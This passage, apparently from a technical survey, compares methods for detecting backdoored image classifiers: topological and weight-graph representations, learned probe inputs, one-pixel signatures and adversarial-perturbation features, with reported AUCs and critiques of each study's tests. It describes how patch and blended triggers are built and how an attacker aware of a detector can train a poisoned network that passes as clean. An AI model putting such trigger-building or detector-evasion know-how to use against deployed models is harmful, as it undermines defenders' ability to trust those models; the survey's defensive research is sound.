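| 120 ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 |
| 120 DenseNet-121s, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50s from the first TrojAI round | 0.87 |
| DenseNet-121s from the first TrojAI round | 0.69 |

On the four collections that Zheng and colleagues trained themselves, no rival method scored above 0.81. One rival method, which used singular values and norms of the correlation matrix without any topology, reached 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 ResNets, so the correlations alone contain part of the signal. These collections are fairly easy because every poisoned network has the same trigger shape. Each test run used only 24 to 28 networks.

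The results were worse on the TrojAI networks, whose triggers were randomly generated polygons. On the DenseNets, the topological detector was about as accurate as Universal Litmus Patterns (0.62 against 0.63). Zheng and colleagues reported each architecture separately and left out Inception-v3, the third architecture in the round. They did not train the detector on one architecture and test it on another, although its twelve inputs would allow that.

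### Choosing neurons in a large network

Persistent homology quickly becomes computationally demanding as graphs grow, because the number of triangles increases with the cube of the number of neurons. Zheng and colleagues timed their computation on graphs of 1,496 neurons. A complete graph of that size has about 558 million nodes, edges and triangles, and the largest cases took around two minutes each. ResNet-18 has 4,800 convolutional channels, so even one neuron per channel would give about 18 billion triangles. If every position in a channel counts as a neuron, the first convolution alone has 65,536 neurons for a 32×32 image.

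The defender therefore has to work with a sample of neurons. Zheng and colleagues do not give a rule for choosing it or explain why they used 1,496 neurons.

The rule matters when architectures differ, because the average death time depends on how many near-duplicates the sample contains. In the earlier example, one hidden unit of the tiny ReLU network was split into two equal halves. The halves are perfectly correlated, so one of them dies at threshold 0 and lowers the average, as poisoning does, while the cycles don't change. A wide network with many redundant neurons could therefore look poisoned on the first feature even if it is clean. Sampling the same number of neurons from every network would equalise $m$, but wide networks might still have more redundancy.

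### Graphs of weights

The second kind of graph is built directly from the weights, so it needs no images. In *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023) give each neuron or channel a node and each weight an edge. They call this a parameter graph, as opposed to the more familiar computation graph, which has a node for every activation. A 2×2 filter has four weights, but on a 32×32 image it helps compute about a thousand activations, and a computation graph would repeat the weights for each one.

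The narrow MNIST network's parameter graph would have 575 nodes: one for the input channel, 48 for convolutional channels, 522 for neurons and four for biases (one per layer). It would have 281,034 edges, one per weight or bias. The wide network's graph has more of both.

A graph neural network turns graphs of either size into vectors of one length. It stores a list of numbers, or features, at each node $i$ ($v_i$) and on each edge ($e_{ij}$), and updates them in rounds of message passing:

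$$v_i \leftarrow f_1\Big(v_i,\ \sum_{j} f_2(v_i, v_j, e_{ij})\Big), \qquad e_{ij} \leftarrow f_3(v_i, v_j, e_{ij}).$$

The sum runs over the edges that meet at node $i$. The functions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are small trained networks, and each is the same everywhere in the graph. Every round spreads information one edge further. At the end, Lim and colleagues average the features of all the edges:

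$$r = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} e_{ij}.$$

The length of $r$ depends only on how many features each edge has, not on the number of edges.

A simplified version shows what this adds to summary statistics. In the tiny network, each hidden unit's feature is its incoming weight, and each outgoing weight is then multiplied by the feature of the unit it leaves.

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Products | Sum | Average |
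|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, −2 | 1, 5 | 3, −10 | −7 | −3.5 |
| Hidden units reordered | −2, 3 | 5, 1 | −10, 3 | −7 | −3.5 |
| Only outgoing weights swapped | 3, −2 | 5, 1 | 15, −2 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Second unit split in two | 3, −2, −2 | 1, 2.5, 2.5 | 3, −5, −5 | −7 | −2.3 |

The first two networks compute the same function and get the same result. The third computes a different function and gets a different result, although its sorted weights are identical to the original's. The fourth computes the same function as the original but has a different average, so the average over edges still depends on width. Summing avoids this here, but a sum tends to grow with the number of edges in ordinary networks, where the extra units are not copies.

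### Why the numbering of nodes does not matter

Reordering hidden units changes only the numbering of the graph's nodes, because each unit keeps its edges. Message passing applies the same functions at every node and adds up messages, whose order doesn't matter, so renumbering the nodes only renumbers the updated features. The final average over the nodes doesn't depend on their numbering.

*Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024) states this for a graph of $n$ nodes. With node features in a matrix $V$, edge features in a matrix $E$ and a permutation matrix $P$, a renumbering is

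$$(V, E) \;\mapsto\; (PV,\ PEP^\top).$$

There are $n!$ such renumberings, including all the harmless reorderings of hidden units and many others, some of which change what the network computes. Exchanging two output neurons, for example, exchanges the classes that the network predicts. Designers therefore add positional encodings. These labels are the same for all the hidden units in a layer but differ between layers and between individual inputs and outputs. For poisoning detection it might be better to leave the output neurons unlabelled, since renumbering the classes doesn't make a poisoned network clean.

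### Kernels, skip connections and activation functions

The grid of weights that connects one input channel to one output channel is a kernel. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on hierarchical graph metanetworks, encode kernels and several other parts differently from Lim and colleagues:

| Part of the network | Lim and colleagues | Kalogeropoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | One edge per weight, labelled with its position | One edge holding the whole kernel |
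| Bias | Edge from a bias node | Feature of the channel's node |
| Batch normalisation | Edges from additional nodes | Scale on an edge to a new node, shift on that node |
| Skip connection | Edges with weight 1 | Edges between matching channels |

Giving each weight its own edge handles mixed kernel sizes easily, because a 3×3 kernel has nine edges and a 5×5 kernel has 25. Putting the whole kernel on one edge reduces the graph for ResNet-18 from 11 million edges to about 1.4 million. But each edge then has 9 or 25 features, so a collection with both kernel sizes needs padding or a separate input function for each size.

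The graph must include skip connections, even those without weights, because they limit which reorderings are harmless. Once they are included, the designer no longer has to work out the permitted reorderings by hand for each architecture.

The weights don't record activation functions, so these go into the node labels. All the units in a layer share the same label, so reordering them doesn't affect it. However, the detector can't use a label for an activation function that never appeared in training. Lim and colleagues also don't account for the rescaling that ReLU allows, so two networks that differ only in that rescaling can still get different vectors.

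### Metanetworks without graphs

Earlier metanetworks that respected permutation symmetry, such as those in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, used layers designed by hand for one input architecture. Lim and colleagues could not include those methods in their main comparison because those methods cannot process normalisation layers or networks of different sizes. A graph metanetwork applies the same three functions to any graph, so one trained metanetwork can accept networks of different sizes, including those with normalisation layers.

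Lim and colleagues tested this by predicting networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained the metanetwork on narrow networks and tested it on wider ones. Kendall's $\tau$ between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.87 on CNNs and 0.78 on a mixed collection that included ResNets and vision transformers. A metanetwork that took the flattened weights as input scored 0.76 and 0.57, and one that treated the weights as an unordered set, ignoring which belonged together, scored 0.68 and 0.38. Message passing helped with unseen widths, but none of the networks had more than 88,000 parameters and none was poisoned.

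Weight tokenisation is another way to handle networks of different sizes. SANE, the main example, cuts weight matrices into pieces called tokens and feeds the sequence to a transformer, a network that accepts sequences of varying length. It learns the representation without labels by training an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the tokens. SANE can process large networks, but Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that it ignores the graph and the symmetries. Reordering the hidden units changes the tokens, and the transformer has to learn from examples that the change is irrelevant.

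In their own test of predicting ResNet-18 accuracy, SANE had a $\tau$ of 0.63, compared with 0.84 for StatNN's layer-by-layer statistics and 0.90 for an ordinary graph metanetwork. They attribute the low score mainly to a training set about a fifth the size of the one SANE's developers used. They did not include SANE in their poisoning test.

### Pooling channels into layers and blocks

ResNet-18's parameter graph is still large, and message passing moves information only one edge per round. The hierarchical method of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues shrinks the graph partway through:

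1. Build the parameter graph and run one round of message passing on it.
2. Merge all the channels of a layer into one node, and all the weights between two layers into one edge. Each merged feature comes from the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the features it replaces.
3. Run more rounds on the resulting layer graph.
4. Optionally, merge the layers of each residual block, the group of layers that a skip connection spans, and run further rounds on the block graph.
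5. Combine the remaining features into one vector.

| Graph of a ResNet-18 | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter graph | 10,125 | 1,405,184 |
| Layer graph | 43 | 50 |
| Block graph | 10 | 9 |

The second step removes the order of the hidden units, as StatNN does, but it summarises features that have already passed through a trained network instead of raw weights. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues show that StatNN is roughly the special case of their method with no message passing, and that an ordinary (flat) graph metanetwork is the case with no merging.

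For a suspect network with $L$ layers of width $d$, a flat metanetwork with $K$ rounds and $w$ features per edge needs memory in proportion to $Ld^2Kw$. The hierarchical version needs about

$$Ld^2(k_1+1)w_1 + Lk_2w_2,$$

where $k_1$ is the number of rounds on the parameter graph, $k_2$ is the number on the layer graph, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the corresponding numbers of features. With $k_1=1$, adding rounds increases only the small second term. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained on four ResNet-18s at a time, the flat version ran out of memory on a 64 GB processor after three rounds. The hierarchical version used about 18 GB, and this barely changed up to 17 rounds.

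The resources needed still grow with the number of parameters, because the first round has to visit every edge. A version that uses row and column averages of each weight matrix in the first round reduced memory use to about 7 GB. It was also the only version that could process a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on one processor.

### Detecting poisoned ResNet-18s

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 200 poisoned ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for each of three attacks. BadNets uses an opaque white 3×3 patch in a corner of the image. Blended uses the same patch at 20% strength. WaNet warps the whole image so slightly that people don't notice. The researchers chose each network's target class at random and poisoned between 5% and 50% of the training images.

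Every poisoned network has a clean twin with the same random seed and training settings, and both twins are always in the same split of the data. A detector therefore can't succeed by recognising the settings that poisoned networks happen to have. The detectors trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean networks for one attack at a time, with these AUCs:

| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
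|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Flat, with graph transformer | 0.978 | 0.430 | 0.578 |
| Hierarchical, message passing only | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Hierarchical, with graph transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A graph transformer lets distant nodes exchange information directly instead of through a chain of neighbours. The scores are averages over three random seeds, except for the flat graph transformer, which was run once. The hierarchical detector without the transformer was unstable on BadNets, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

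The best hierarchical detector's AUC is at most 0.014 higher than StatNN's. The difference is larger when the detectors have to classify each network as poisoned or clean. The hierarchical detector caught 99% of the BadNets networks, compared with 78% for StatNN, and more than 99% of the WaNet networks, compared with 89% for StatNN.

These figures come from fewer independent networks than the total count, because Kalogeropoulos and colleagues saved each network at five points in training and counted every copy. On Blended, the flat metanetwork flagged every copy in the test set as poisoned and was right 9.2% of the time. With 1,200 clean copies in the test set, that implies about 120 poisoned ones, from roughly 25 training runs.

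The poisoning was also heavy. With ten equal classes, relabelling 5% of the images raises the target class's share of the training set from 10% to 14.5%, and relabelling 50% raises it to 55%. Some of the trace could come from this imbalance instead of the trigger. Fields and colleagues found that class size did not explain their final-layer signature, but the ResNet-18 test has no comparable control, such as clean networks trained on equally unbalanced labels. Poisoning only 1% of the images would probably leave a fainter trace.

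### Why plain statistics beat the flat metanetwork

StatNN's near-perfect scores on Blended and WaNet are surprising because a graph metanetwork can in principle do everything StatNN does. Lim and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks. However, their proof relies on a global feature that every node can read and update, and they left that feature out of their experiments. A proof that suitable functions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ exist also doesn't mean that training will find them.

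Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that simple statistics are less prone to overfitting when examples are scarce, and here each attack had 200 poisoned networks in all. One of their results supports this. When the detectors had to sort networks into clean, BadNets, Blended and WaNet, with all the attacks in the training set, the flat metanetwork's AUC was 0.959. If that is an average over the four classes, as is usual, it could not be so high with two of the attacks still near 0.5. The flat metanetwork can apparently detect the traces of Blended and WaNet but failed to learn them from one attack's examples.

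The final average may add to the problem. Three convolutions contain 56% of the edges in ResNet-18's parameter graph, and the output layer contains 0.4%. If the flat metanetwork averages over all edges, as Lim and colleagues do, a change confined to the output layer hardly affects that average. StatNN, by contrast, gives each layer its own 14 numbers, and the hierarchical method gives each layer its own node.

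The distance between nodes also matters. The two furthest nodes in ResNet-18's parameter graph are 18 edges apart. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues could give the flat metanetwork only a few rounds, so it could not relate an early filter to the output layer. On small vision transformers, where more rounds fitted in memory, increasing them from two to eight raised the flat version's $\tau$ for predicting accuracy from 0.856 to 0.916, close to the hierarchical version's 0.919. In the poisoning test, adding a graph transformer to the layer graph moved the hierarchical detector from below StatNN to above it on BadNets and WaNet.

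Message passing between individual neurons is less clearly useful. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues removed it from the hierarchical method, the accuracy predictions for ResNet-18s were just as good, with a $\tau$ of 0.898 against 0.893. They did not repeat this for poisoning. If the result carries over, most of the benefit comes from per-layer statistics and a good way of combining them, and the pairing of individual weights, the main reason to use a graph, matters little.

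### Accuracy predictions on unseen vision transformers

Every network in the poisoning test is a ResNet-18, so the test provides no evidence about other architectures. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also tested on unseen architectures, but in that test they predicted the accuracy of clean vision transformers.

They trained transformers of 59 sizes, with up to 48 million parameters, and kept six of the sizes out of the metanetworks' training set. On these six sizes, the hierarchical method's $\tau$ was 0.863, compared with 0.795 for StatNN and 0.577 for the flat metanetwork. However, the unseen sizes are fairly similar to the ones used in training, because every transformer was cut down from one of the same eight pretrained models. The architectures differ in depth and width but are all of one kind.

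The methods' relative performance changed on nine larger architectures, with 60 to 86 million parameters. StatNN's $\tau$ was 0.445, the hierarchical method's 0.207 and the flat metanetwork's 0.079. The hierarchical method's predictions were closer to the true accuracies, but StatNN ranked the networks better, and AUC depends only on the ranking.

A change of pretraining was even harder to handle than a change of size. In another test, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used transformers that shared an architecture but started from five different pretrained models, and held out every network descended from one of those models. On the held-out networks, $\tau$ was 0.203 for the hierarchical method, 0.109 for the flat one and 0.003 for StatNN.

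## Responses to a fixed set of inputs

Networks trained for the same task accept the same kind of image and return one score per class, however different their layers are. A defender can therefore ignore the weights, feed every network the same $M$ images and join the outputs into one vector:

$$r(f) = \big[f(x_1),\ f(x_2),\ \dots,\ f(x_M)\big].$$

With $M$ probe images and $K$ classes, the vector has $KM$ numbers. Ten probes turn any ten-class network into 100 numbers, whether it is a LeNet-5 or a ResNet-50. Each number means the same thing in both networks. For example, entry 23 is the score for the third class on the third probe.

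The tiny ReLU network $\phi(3x)+5\phi(-2x)$ shows which differences in the weights disappear. Here the two probes are $x=-1$ and $x=1$.

| Network | Output at −1 | Output at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 3 |
| Hidden units reordered | 10 | 3 |
| First unit's incoming weight doubled, outgoing weight halved | 10 | 3 |
| Second unit split in two | 10 | 3 |
| Only outgoing weights swapped | 2 | 15 |
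| Extra unit $100\,\phi(x-4)$ added | 10 | 3 |

The first four networks compute the same function and get the same vector, including the wider one, which had different weight statistics and a different graph average. The fifth computes a different function and gets a different vector. The last, like a poisoned network, behaves normally until $x$ passes 4. At $x=5$ it outputs 115 instead of 15, but neither probe is above 4, so its vector does not reflect this. The usefulness of this kind of representation therefore depends on the choice of probes.

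### Changing one pixel at a time

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, use a very large set of simple probes. They start with a black image, change one pixel at a time, and try 256 brightness values for it. For each class $k$ and pixel $(i,j)$, they keep the highest probability that the network gives:

$$S_k(i,j) = \max_{v\in[0,1]} p_f\big(y=k \mid I_{i,j,v}\big),$$

where $I_{i,j,v}$ is the black image with pixel $(i,j)$ set to $v$. For images of height $H$ and width $W$, the result is a stack of $K$ maps with $H\times W\times K$ numbers in total. An MNIST network gets 28×28×10 = 7,840 numbers, at a cost of 28×28×256 = 200,704 queries. For colour images, Huang and colleagues change all three colour values together, so the number of queries per pixel stays the same. A 224×224 image would still need about 12.8 million.

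They reason that a poisoned network has learned to react strongly to a small local pattern, so even one pixel may have an unusually large effect. In their averaged MNIST signatures, the highest value was 0.27 for clean networks and 0.33 for poisoned ones. For German traffic signs, the highest values were 0.03 and 0.08.

Their abstract describes the signature as the largest change in the prediction, but the formula takes the highest probability. The two differ because the images tried include the black image. Suppose a pixel raises the probability of class 1 from 0.30 to 0.35 in one network and from 0.05 to 0.10 in another. Both changes are 0.05, but the signatures contain 0.35 and 0.10. Subtracting the black image's probability would remove this difference, which the pixel does not cause.

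The detector is a small CNN that takes the signature as an image with $K$ channels. Huang and colleagues trained it on 300 clean networks and 300 poisoned ones, with random patches at random positions as triggers. They tested it on another 300 of each, using pictures from Fashion-MNIST as triggers, none of which had appeared in training. For ImageNet they used 100 of each instead of 300.

| Images | Architecture in training and test | One-pixel signature | Neural Cleanse |
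|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 95.7% | 60.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-5 | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| German traffic signs | CNN with six convolutions | 88.5% | 60.7% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 54.4% |

The scores are "detection rates", apparently meaning accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also tested the detector on unseen architectures, though only on MNIST. They trained it on two of LeNet-5, ResNet-8 and VGG-10 and tested it on the third. It scored 85.2% on LeNet-5 (with a spread of 5.9 points), 76.5% on ResNet-8 (12.1) and 80.0% on VGG-10 (3.6). Some of what the detector learned clearly carries over, but its LeNet-5 score is about ten points below the 95.7% it reached when trained on that architecture. They give no such comparison for the other two. They call the signature architecture-agnostic, which is true of how they compute it but only partly true of the detector.

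### Learning the probes together with the detector

A few well-chosen probes can replace the 200,704 simple ones. Kolouri and colleagues use at most ten, which they call Universal Litmus Patterns, and learn their pixels at the same time as the detector. With $z_m$ for the probes, $h$ for the detector and $c_n$ for the label of network $f_n$, they minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\Big(h\big([f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)]\big),\,c_n\Big) + \lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert\nabla z_m\rVert_1$$

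over both the probes and the detector. The first term is the detector's classification loss. The second penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the probes smooth. Each training step works as follows:

1. Feed the current probes to a training network and join its outputs.
2. Pass the joined vector to the detector and compute the loss.
3. Trace the loss back through the detector and the network to the pixels of the probes, leaving the network's weights fixed.
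4. Adjust the detector and the pixels to reduce the loss.

Step 3 needs the weights of the training networks, but the defender has those. A suspect network only has to process the finished probes.

To see how much learned inputs improve detection, Kolouri and colleagues also trained a detector on responses to random noise. The table gives AUCs for networks with unseen triggers.

| Networks | 10 noise probes | 1 learned probe | 5 learned probes | 10 learned probes |
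|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, VGG-like | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| German traffic signs, ResNet-like | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Noise probes are nearly useless on every dataset except MNIST, and using more of them does not help. On MNIST, one noise probe scored 0.94 and ten scored 0.86, probably because the extra numbers made it easier for the detector to fit coincidences. This may also be why ten learned probes did slightly worse than five on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Ten probes there give 2,000 numbers per network, and the whole collection had only 2,000 networks.

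The learned probes also worked on lightly poisoned networks. When Kolouri and colleagues reduced the ratio of poisoned to clean training images on MNIST from 50% to 1%, detection with five learned probes stayed above 95%, while detection with noise fell to almost 60%.

They suggest that each probe becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a poisoned network is likely to react to some part of it. If so, the probes should work best on triggers that resemble those in the collection. Their test of trigger size fits this. Five probes learned from traffic-sign networks with 7×7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5×5 triggers, and the reverse gave 0.80.

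Kolouri and colleagues tried to make the probes less dependent on architecture by applying dropout to the training networks. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, so each network behaves like a series of slightly different ones. This imitates changes in width, but not changes in depth or activation function, or the addition of skip connections.

To test other architectures, Kolouri and colleagues trained 600 VGG-like traffic-sign networks with random depths and widths, and 400 ResNet-like ones. Half of each type were poisoned. Probes learned on one fixed architecture still separated poisoned from clean networks when the architectures were random but of the same type. They also worked across types, from VGG to ResNet and back, with what the researchers call "some sensitivity loss". The researchers present these results as curves and advise defenders to train on the same type of architecture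 as the suspect network.

### Shadow models with randomly drawn attacks

Xu and colleagues published a similar detector in the same year, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). It also uses ten probes, learned together with the detector, which in this case is a two-layer network. The main difference is that Xu and colleagues draw a new attack for each poisoned shadow model instead of reusing ten triggers. They add a transparency $\alpha$ to the formula for a patch trigger:

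$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big),$$

where $m$ is again the mask and $t$ holds the trigger's pixels. At $\alpha=0$ the trigger covers the image completely. At $\alpha=0.9$, a white trigger pixel of value 1 over an image pixel of value 0.2 gives 0.1×1 + 0.9×0.2 = 0.28. For image networks, they draw the settings like this:

| Setting | How Xu and colleagues draw it |
|---|---|
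| Mask | Whole image with probability 20%, otherwise a square from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels at a random position |
| Trigger pixels | Each at random between 0 and 1 |
| Transparency, whole image | Between 0.8 and 0.95 |
| Transparency, square | 0 with probability 25%, otherwise between 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Target class | Any class, with equal probability |
| Share of training images poisoned | Between 5% and 50% |

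They train 2,048 poisoned shadow models this way and another 2,048 clean ones. For MNIST this takes about 14 hours, after which the detector takes 2.6 milliseconds to check each suspect network. The detector also did well with only 128 shadow models of each kind.

On MNIST, the AUC was above 0.99 for both patches and blended triggers. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for blended triggers, even though the shadow models were only 39% accurate and the clean suspect networks 61%. The method needed poisoned shadow models to work well on images. A version trained only on clean ones, which flagged any network that looked unusual, had an AUC of at most 0.74 and sometimes 0.5 or less.

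The detector also caught kinds of attack it was not trained on. It was trained only on attacks with a single target class, but it scored 0.99 on all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10. It scored 0.99 again when the attacker retrained a finished network on reconstructed inputs instead of poisoning its training data. Changing the defender's data had a larger effect, and the AUC for patches on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.92 to 0.83 when the shadow models were trained on Tiny-ImageNet.

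Xu and colleagues tested the detector on unseen architectures using ImageNet photographs of dogs and cats. They left out each of six architectures in turn, trained the detector on the other five, and tested it on 16 clean and 16 poisoned networks of the one left out.

| Architecture left out of training | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.84 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.90 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.82 |
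| MobileNet v2 | 0.88 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.86 |

This is a better test than most because the triggers came from the same distribution in training and testing, so mainly the architecture changed. Some of the architectures are closely related, and the detector tested on ResNet-18s had been trained on ResNet-50s. That doesn't seem to have helped much, since MobileNet and GoogLeNet scored higher than the ResNets without having any close relatives in the set.

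With 16 networks of each kind, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.85 is about ±0.14, so the differences between architectures could be chance. Unseen architectures may not be the only reason the average of 0.85 is well below the MNIST scores. Classifying dogs and cats is a harder task, and the detector had far fewer shadow models. The paper describes 64 for each of five architectures, which makes 320, but gives the total as 640. Xu and colleagues do not report how the detector does on this task when it has seen the architecture.

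Both groups also found that an attacker who knows the learned probes and the detector can add the detector's score to the training loss and produce a poisoned network that passes as clean. To counter this, Xu and colleagues gave the detector random weights, kept them secret and learned only the probes. Attackers who trained against their own random detector were then less successful. The detector's AUC under attack was 0.89 for patches and 0.82 for blended triggers on MNIST, and 0.95 and 0.76 respectively on CIFAR-10.

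### Recording the change that fools a network

The methods so far fix the inputs and record the outputs. Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, do the reverse. They fix the outcome, which is that the network misclassifies most images, and record the change to the input that causes it. This change is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern $\Delta x$ that works on nearly any image it is added to:

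$$\Pr\big[f(x+\Delta x)\neq y\big] \ge 0.8.$$

The researchers build a common pattern step by step from small batches of clean images, computing the direction in which each image would most quickly change class. They expect poisoning to make such patterns smaller, because a small trigger must be able to move images into a poisoned network's target class, and this may bring that class closer to the others.

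Zhang and colleagues compute two perturbations for each network. One has a limit on the change to any single pixel, and the other has a limit on the squared changes added together. Each perturbation then gives 1,537 numbers:

- 256 from the 50×50 window where the perturbation is strongest, which may resemble the trigger.
- 1,280 from MobileNetV3, an existing image network, applied to the whole perturbation as if it were a photograph.
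- 1 for the attack difficulty, $\gamma = E/S$, where $E$ is the sum of the absolute pixel changes and $S$ is the share of images that the perturbation fools.

The full representation has 3,074 numbers, regardless of the number of classes. Unlike trigger reconstruction, the method needs no separate search for each class. But it needs some clean images and the network's gradients, which black-box access doesn't provide. It takes about 560 seconds per network, whereas learned probes take milliseconds.

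The detector's accuracy was 94.4% on MNIST networks, 92.5% on a preliminary TrojAI set of 200 networks and 92.0% on the 1,000 training networks of the first TrojAI round. On the preliminary set's held-out test networks, the AUC was 0.98. Without the attack difficulty, which is a single number, accuracy on the 200 networks fell from 92.5% to 85%.

Zhang and colleagues describe the method as invariant to architecture, but they did not test it on an architecture absent from training. Their MNIST collection and both TrojAI sets each mix three architectures, and they split each collection at random for cross-validation, so all three presumably appeared in training every time. The results show that one detector can handle a mixture of architectures. Clean networks of different architectures may differ in how easily they are fooled, so a clean network with a new, easily fooled architecture could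 look poisoned.

### Generating the probes

Learning each probe's pixels separately gives the training process a lot of freedom. Ten colour probes of 32×32 pixels have 30,720 adjustable values, which can be more than the number of training networks by a factor of ten or more. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, reduce this freedom with a shared generator $G$. Each probe has its own short code $z_i$ of 32 numbers, and

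$$p_i = G(z_i).$$

The generator is a stack of convolutional layers without activation functions. A single linear layer could compute anything this stack can, but training the stack by gradient descent tends to favour simpler solutions. The convolutions also give the probes some local structure, like real images.

Kahana and colleagues tested this by predicting the accuracy of small CIFAR-10 CNNs with three to five layers. With 128 probes, Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.93 for generated probes and 0.89 for separately learned ones. StatNN scored 0.72 and a graph method without probes 0.82. On a similar collection, the generated probes needed about 28 times fewer arithmetic operations than the graph method.

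Kahana and colleagues also found that separately learned probes did no better than random synthetic ones, which seems to contradict Kolouri and colleagues, whose noise probes failed on most datasets. Part of the explanation may be that Kolouri and colleagues used pure noise, while Kahana and colleagues used synthetic pictures of overlapping shapes, which have edges and flat areas. The tasks also differ. An inaccurate network behaves differently from an accurate one on almost any input, so almost any probe gives some information about accuracy. But a poisoned network behaves like a clean one on most inputs, so the probes have to be inputs on which the two differ. Xu and colleagues likewise found that detecting poisoning without learning the probes lowered AUC by as much as 30 percentage points.

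Kahana and colleagues did not test their generator on poisoned networks. Its smoother probes might overfit less to the triggers in the training set, which would help with new triggers, but they might also be worse at reproducing the sharp edges of a small patch.

HTell, a more recent detector from *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), feeds random vectors directly into the network's head, which turns features into class scores. It then looks for a class with unusual responses. Random vectors may reach the target class's region more easily this way, because they don't have to look like a trigger. However, the defender needs access to the inside of the network, and the distribution of the vectors has to suit each architecture, so the probes are no longer the same for every network.

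### Different classes and image sizes

Probing allows models with different hidden layers to be compared, but the comparison still depends on their inputs and outputs. Models in TrojAI's August 2020 round have 5 to 25 classes, so ten probes would give vectors of 50 to 250 numbers. Even when two models' vectors have the same length, their classes may differ or come in a different order. Kahana and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, and it also applies to the other methods that join class scores in a fixed order.

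Sorting the scores for each probe would remove the order of the classes, but it could also remove the trace. Suppose two three-class networks respond to two probes as follows:

| Network | First probe | Second probe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| B | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.2 |

Network A favours its first class on both probes, as a poisoned network might favour its target class. Network B doesn't favour any class consistently. Sorting each response makes the two networks indistinguishable, since every response becomes 0.6, 0.3, 0.1. Averaging the responses before sorting preserves a difference between them, with a top value of 0.6 for A and 0.45 for B. Kolouri and colleagues found that averaging over probes without sorting did no better than joining the outputs and sometimes did worse.

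With the one-pixel signature, Huang and colleagues also trained a detector on each class's map separately, so that a ten-class network provides ten training examples. This detector takes one $H\times W$ map and doesn't depend on the number of classes, but the user has to combine its outputs for all the maps. On traffic signs, training on 15 clean and 15 poisoned networks was enough to match the earlier result with 300 of each, and training on 100 of each raised accuracy from 88% to 97%.

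Image size is easier to deal with because the defender can resize a probe, but the responses may still not be comparable. One pixel is 1/784 of an MNIST image but about 1/50,000 of a 224×224 photograph, so its effect on the output is likely to be much smaller in the photograph. If a probe contains patches the size of likely triggers, rescaling the probe also changes the size of those patches.

### Outputs that vary with the architecture

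Networks trained on the same images learn to produce similar outputs for images like those. Probes are usually nothing like the training images, so training does little to determine how a network responds to them. Two clean networks can therefore respond quite differently to the same probe, and some of that difference may depend on architecture.

Confidence, for example, likely differs between architectures. If a network's three class scores before softmax are 2, 1 and 0, its probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A network with scores of 4, 2 and 0 ranks the classes in the same order but gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Kolouri and colleagues use the scores before softmax, which are twice as large for the second network. If an architecture tends to produce larger scores, the detector may misclassify them as a reaction to a trigger.

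Kahana and colleagues' results suggest that much of what probes measure is confidence. They trained a predictor using only the entropy of each response, which is low when a network strongly favours one class and high when it spreads its probability evenly. The predictor's $\tau$ was 0.88, close to the full method's 0.93. Confidence is useful for predicting accuracy, but a poisoning detector has to separate confidence caused by a trigger from confidence that is normal for the architecture. The detector can learn what is normal only for architectures in its training set, and *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that existing learned detectors do not generalise well to others.

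## Training the representation to ignore architecture

Yang and colleagues measured how badly learned probes generalise on networks trained on German traffic signs and poisoned with small patches (BadNets). They retrained the detectors of Xu and colleagues and of Kolouri and colleagues and tested each on four architectures, with these AUCs:

| Detector | Architectures in training | Simple CNN | SENet18 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
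|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Simple CNN | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Xu and colleagues | Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Kolouri and colleagues | Simple CNN | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Kolouri and colleagues | Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

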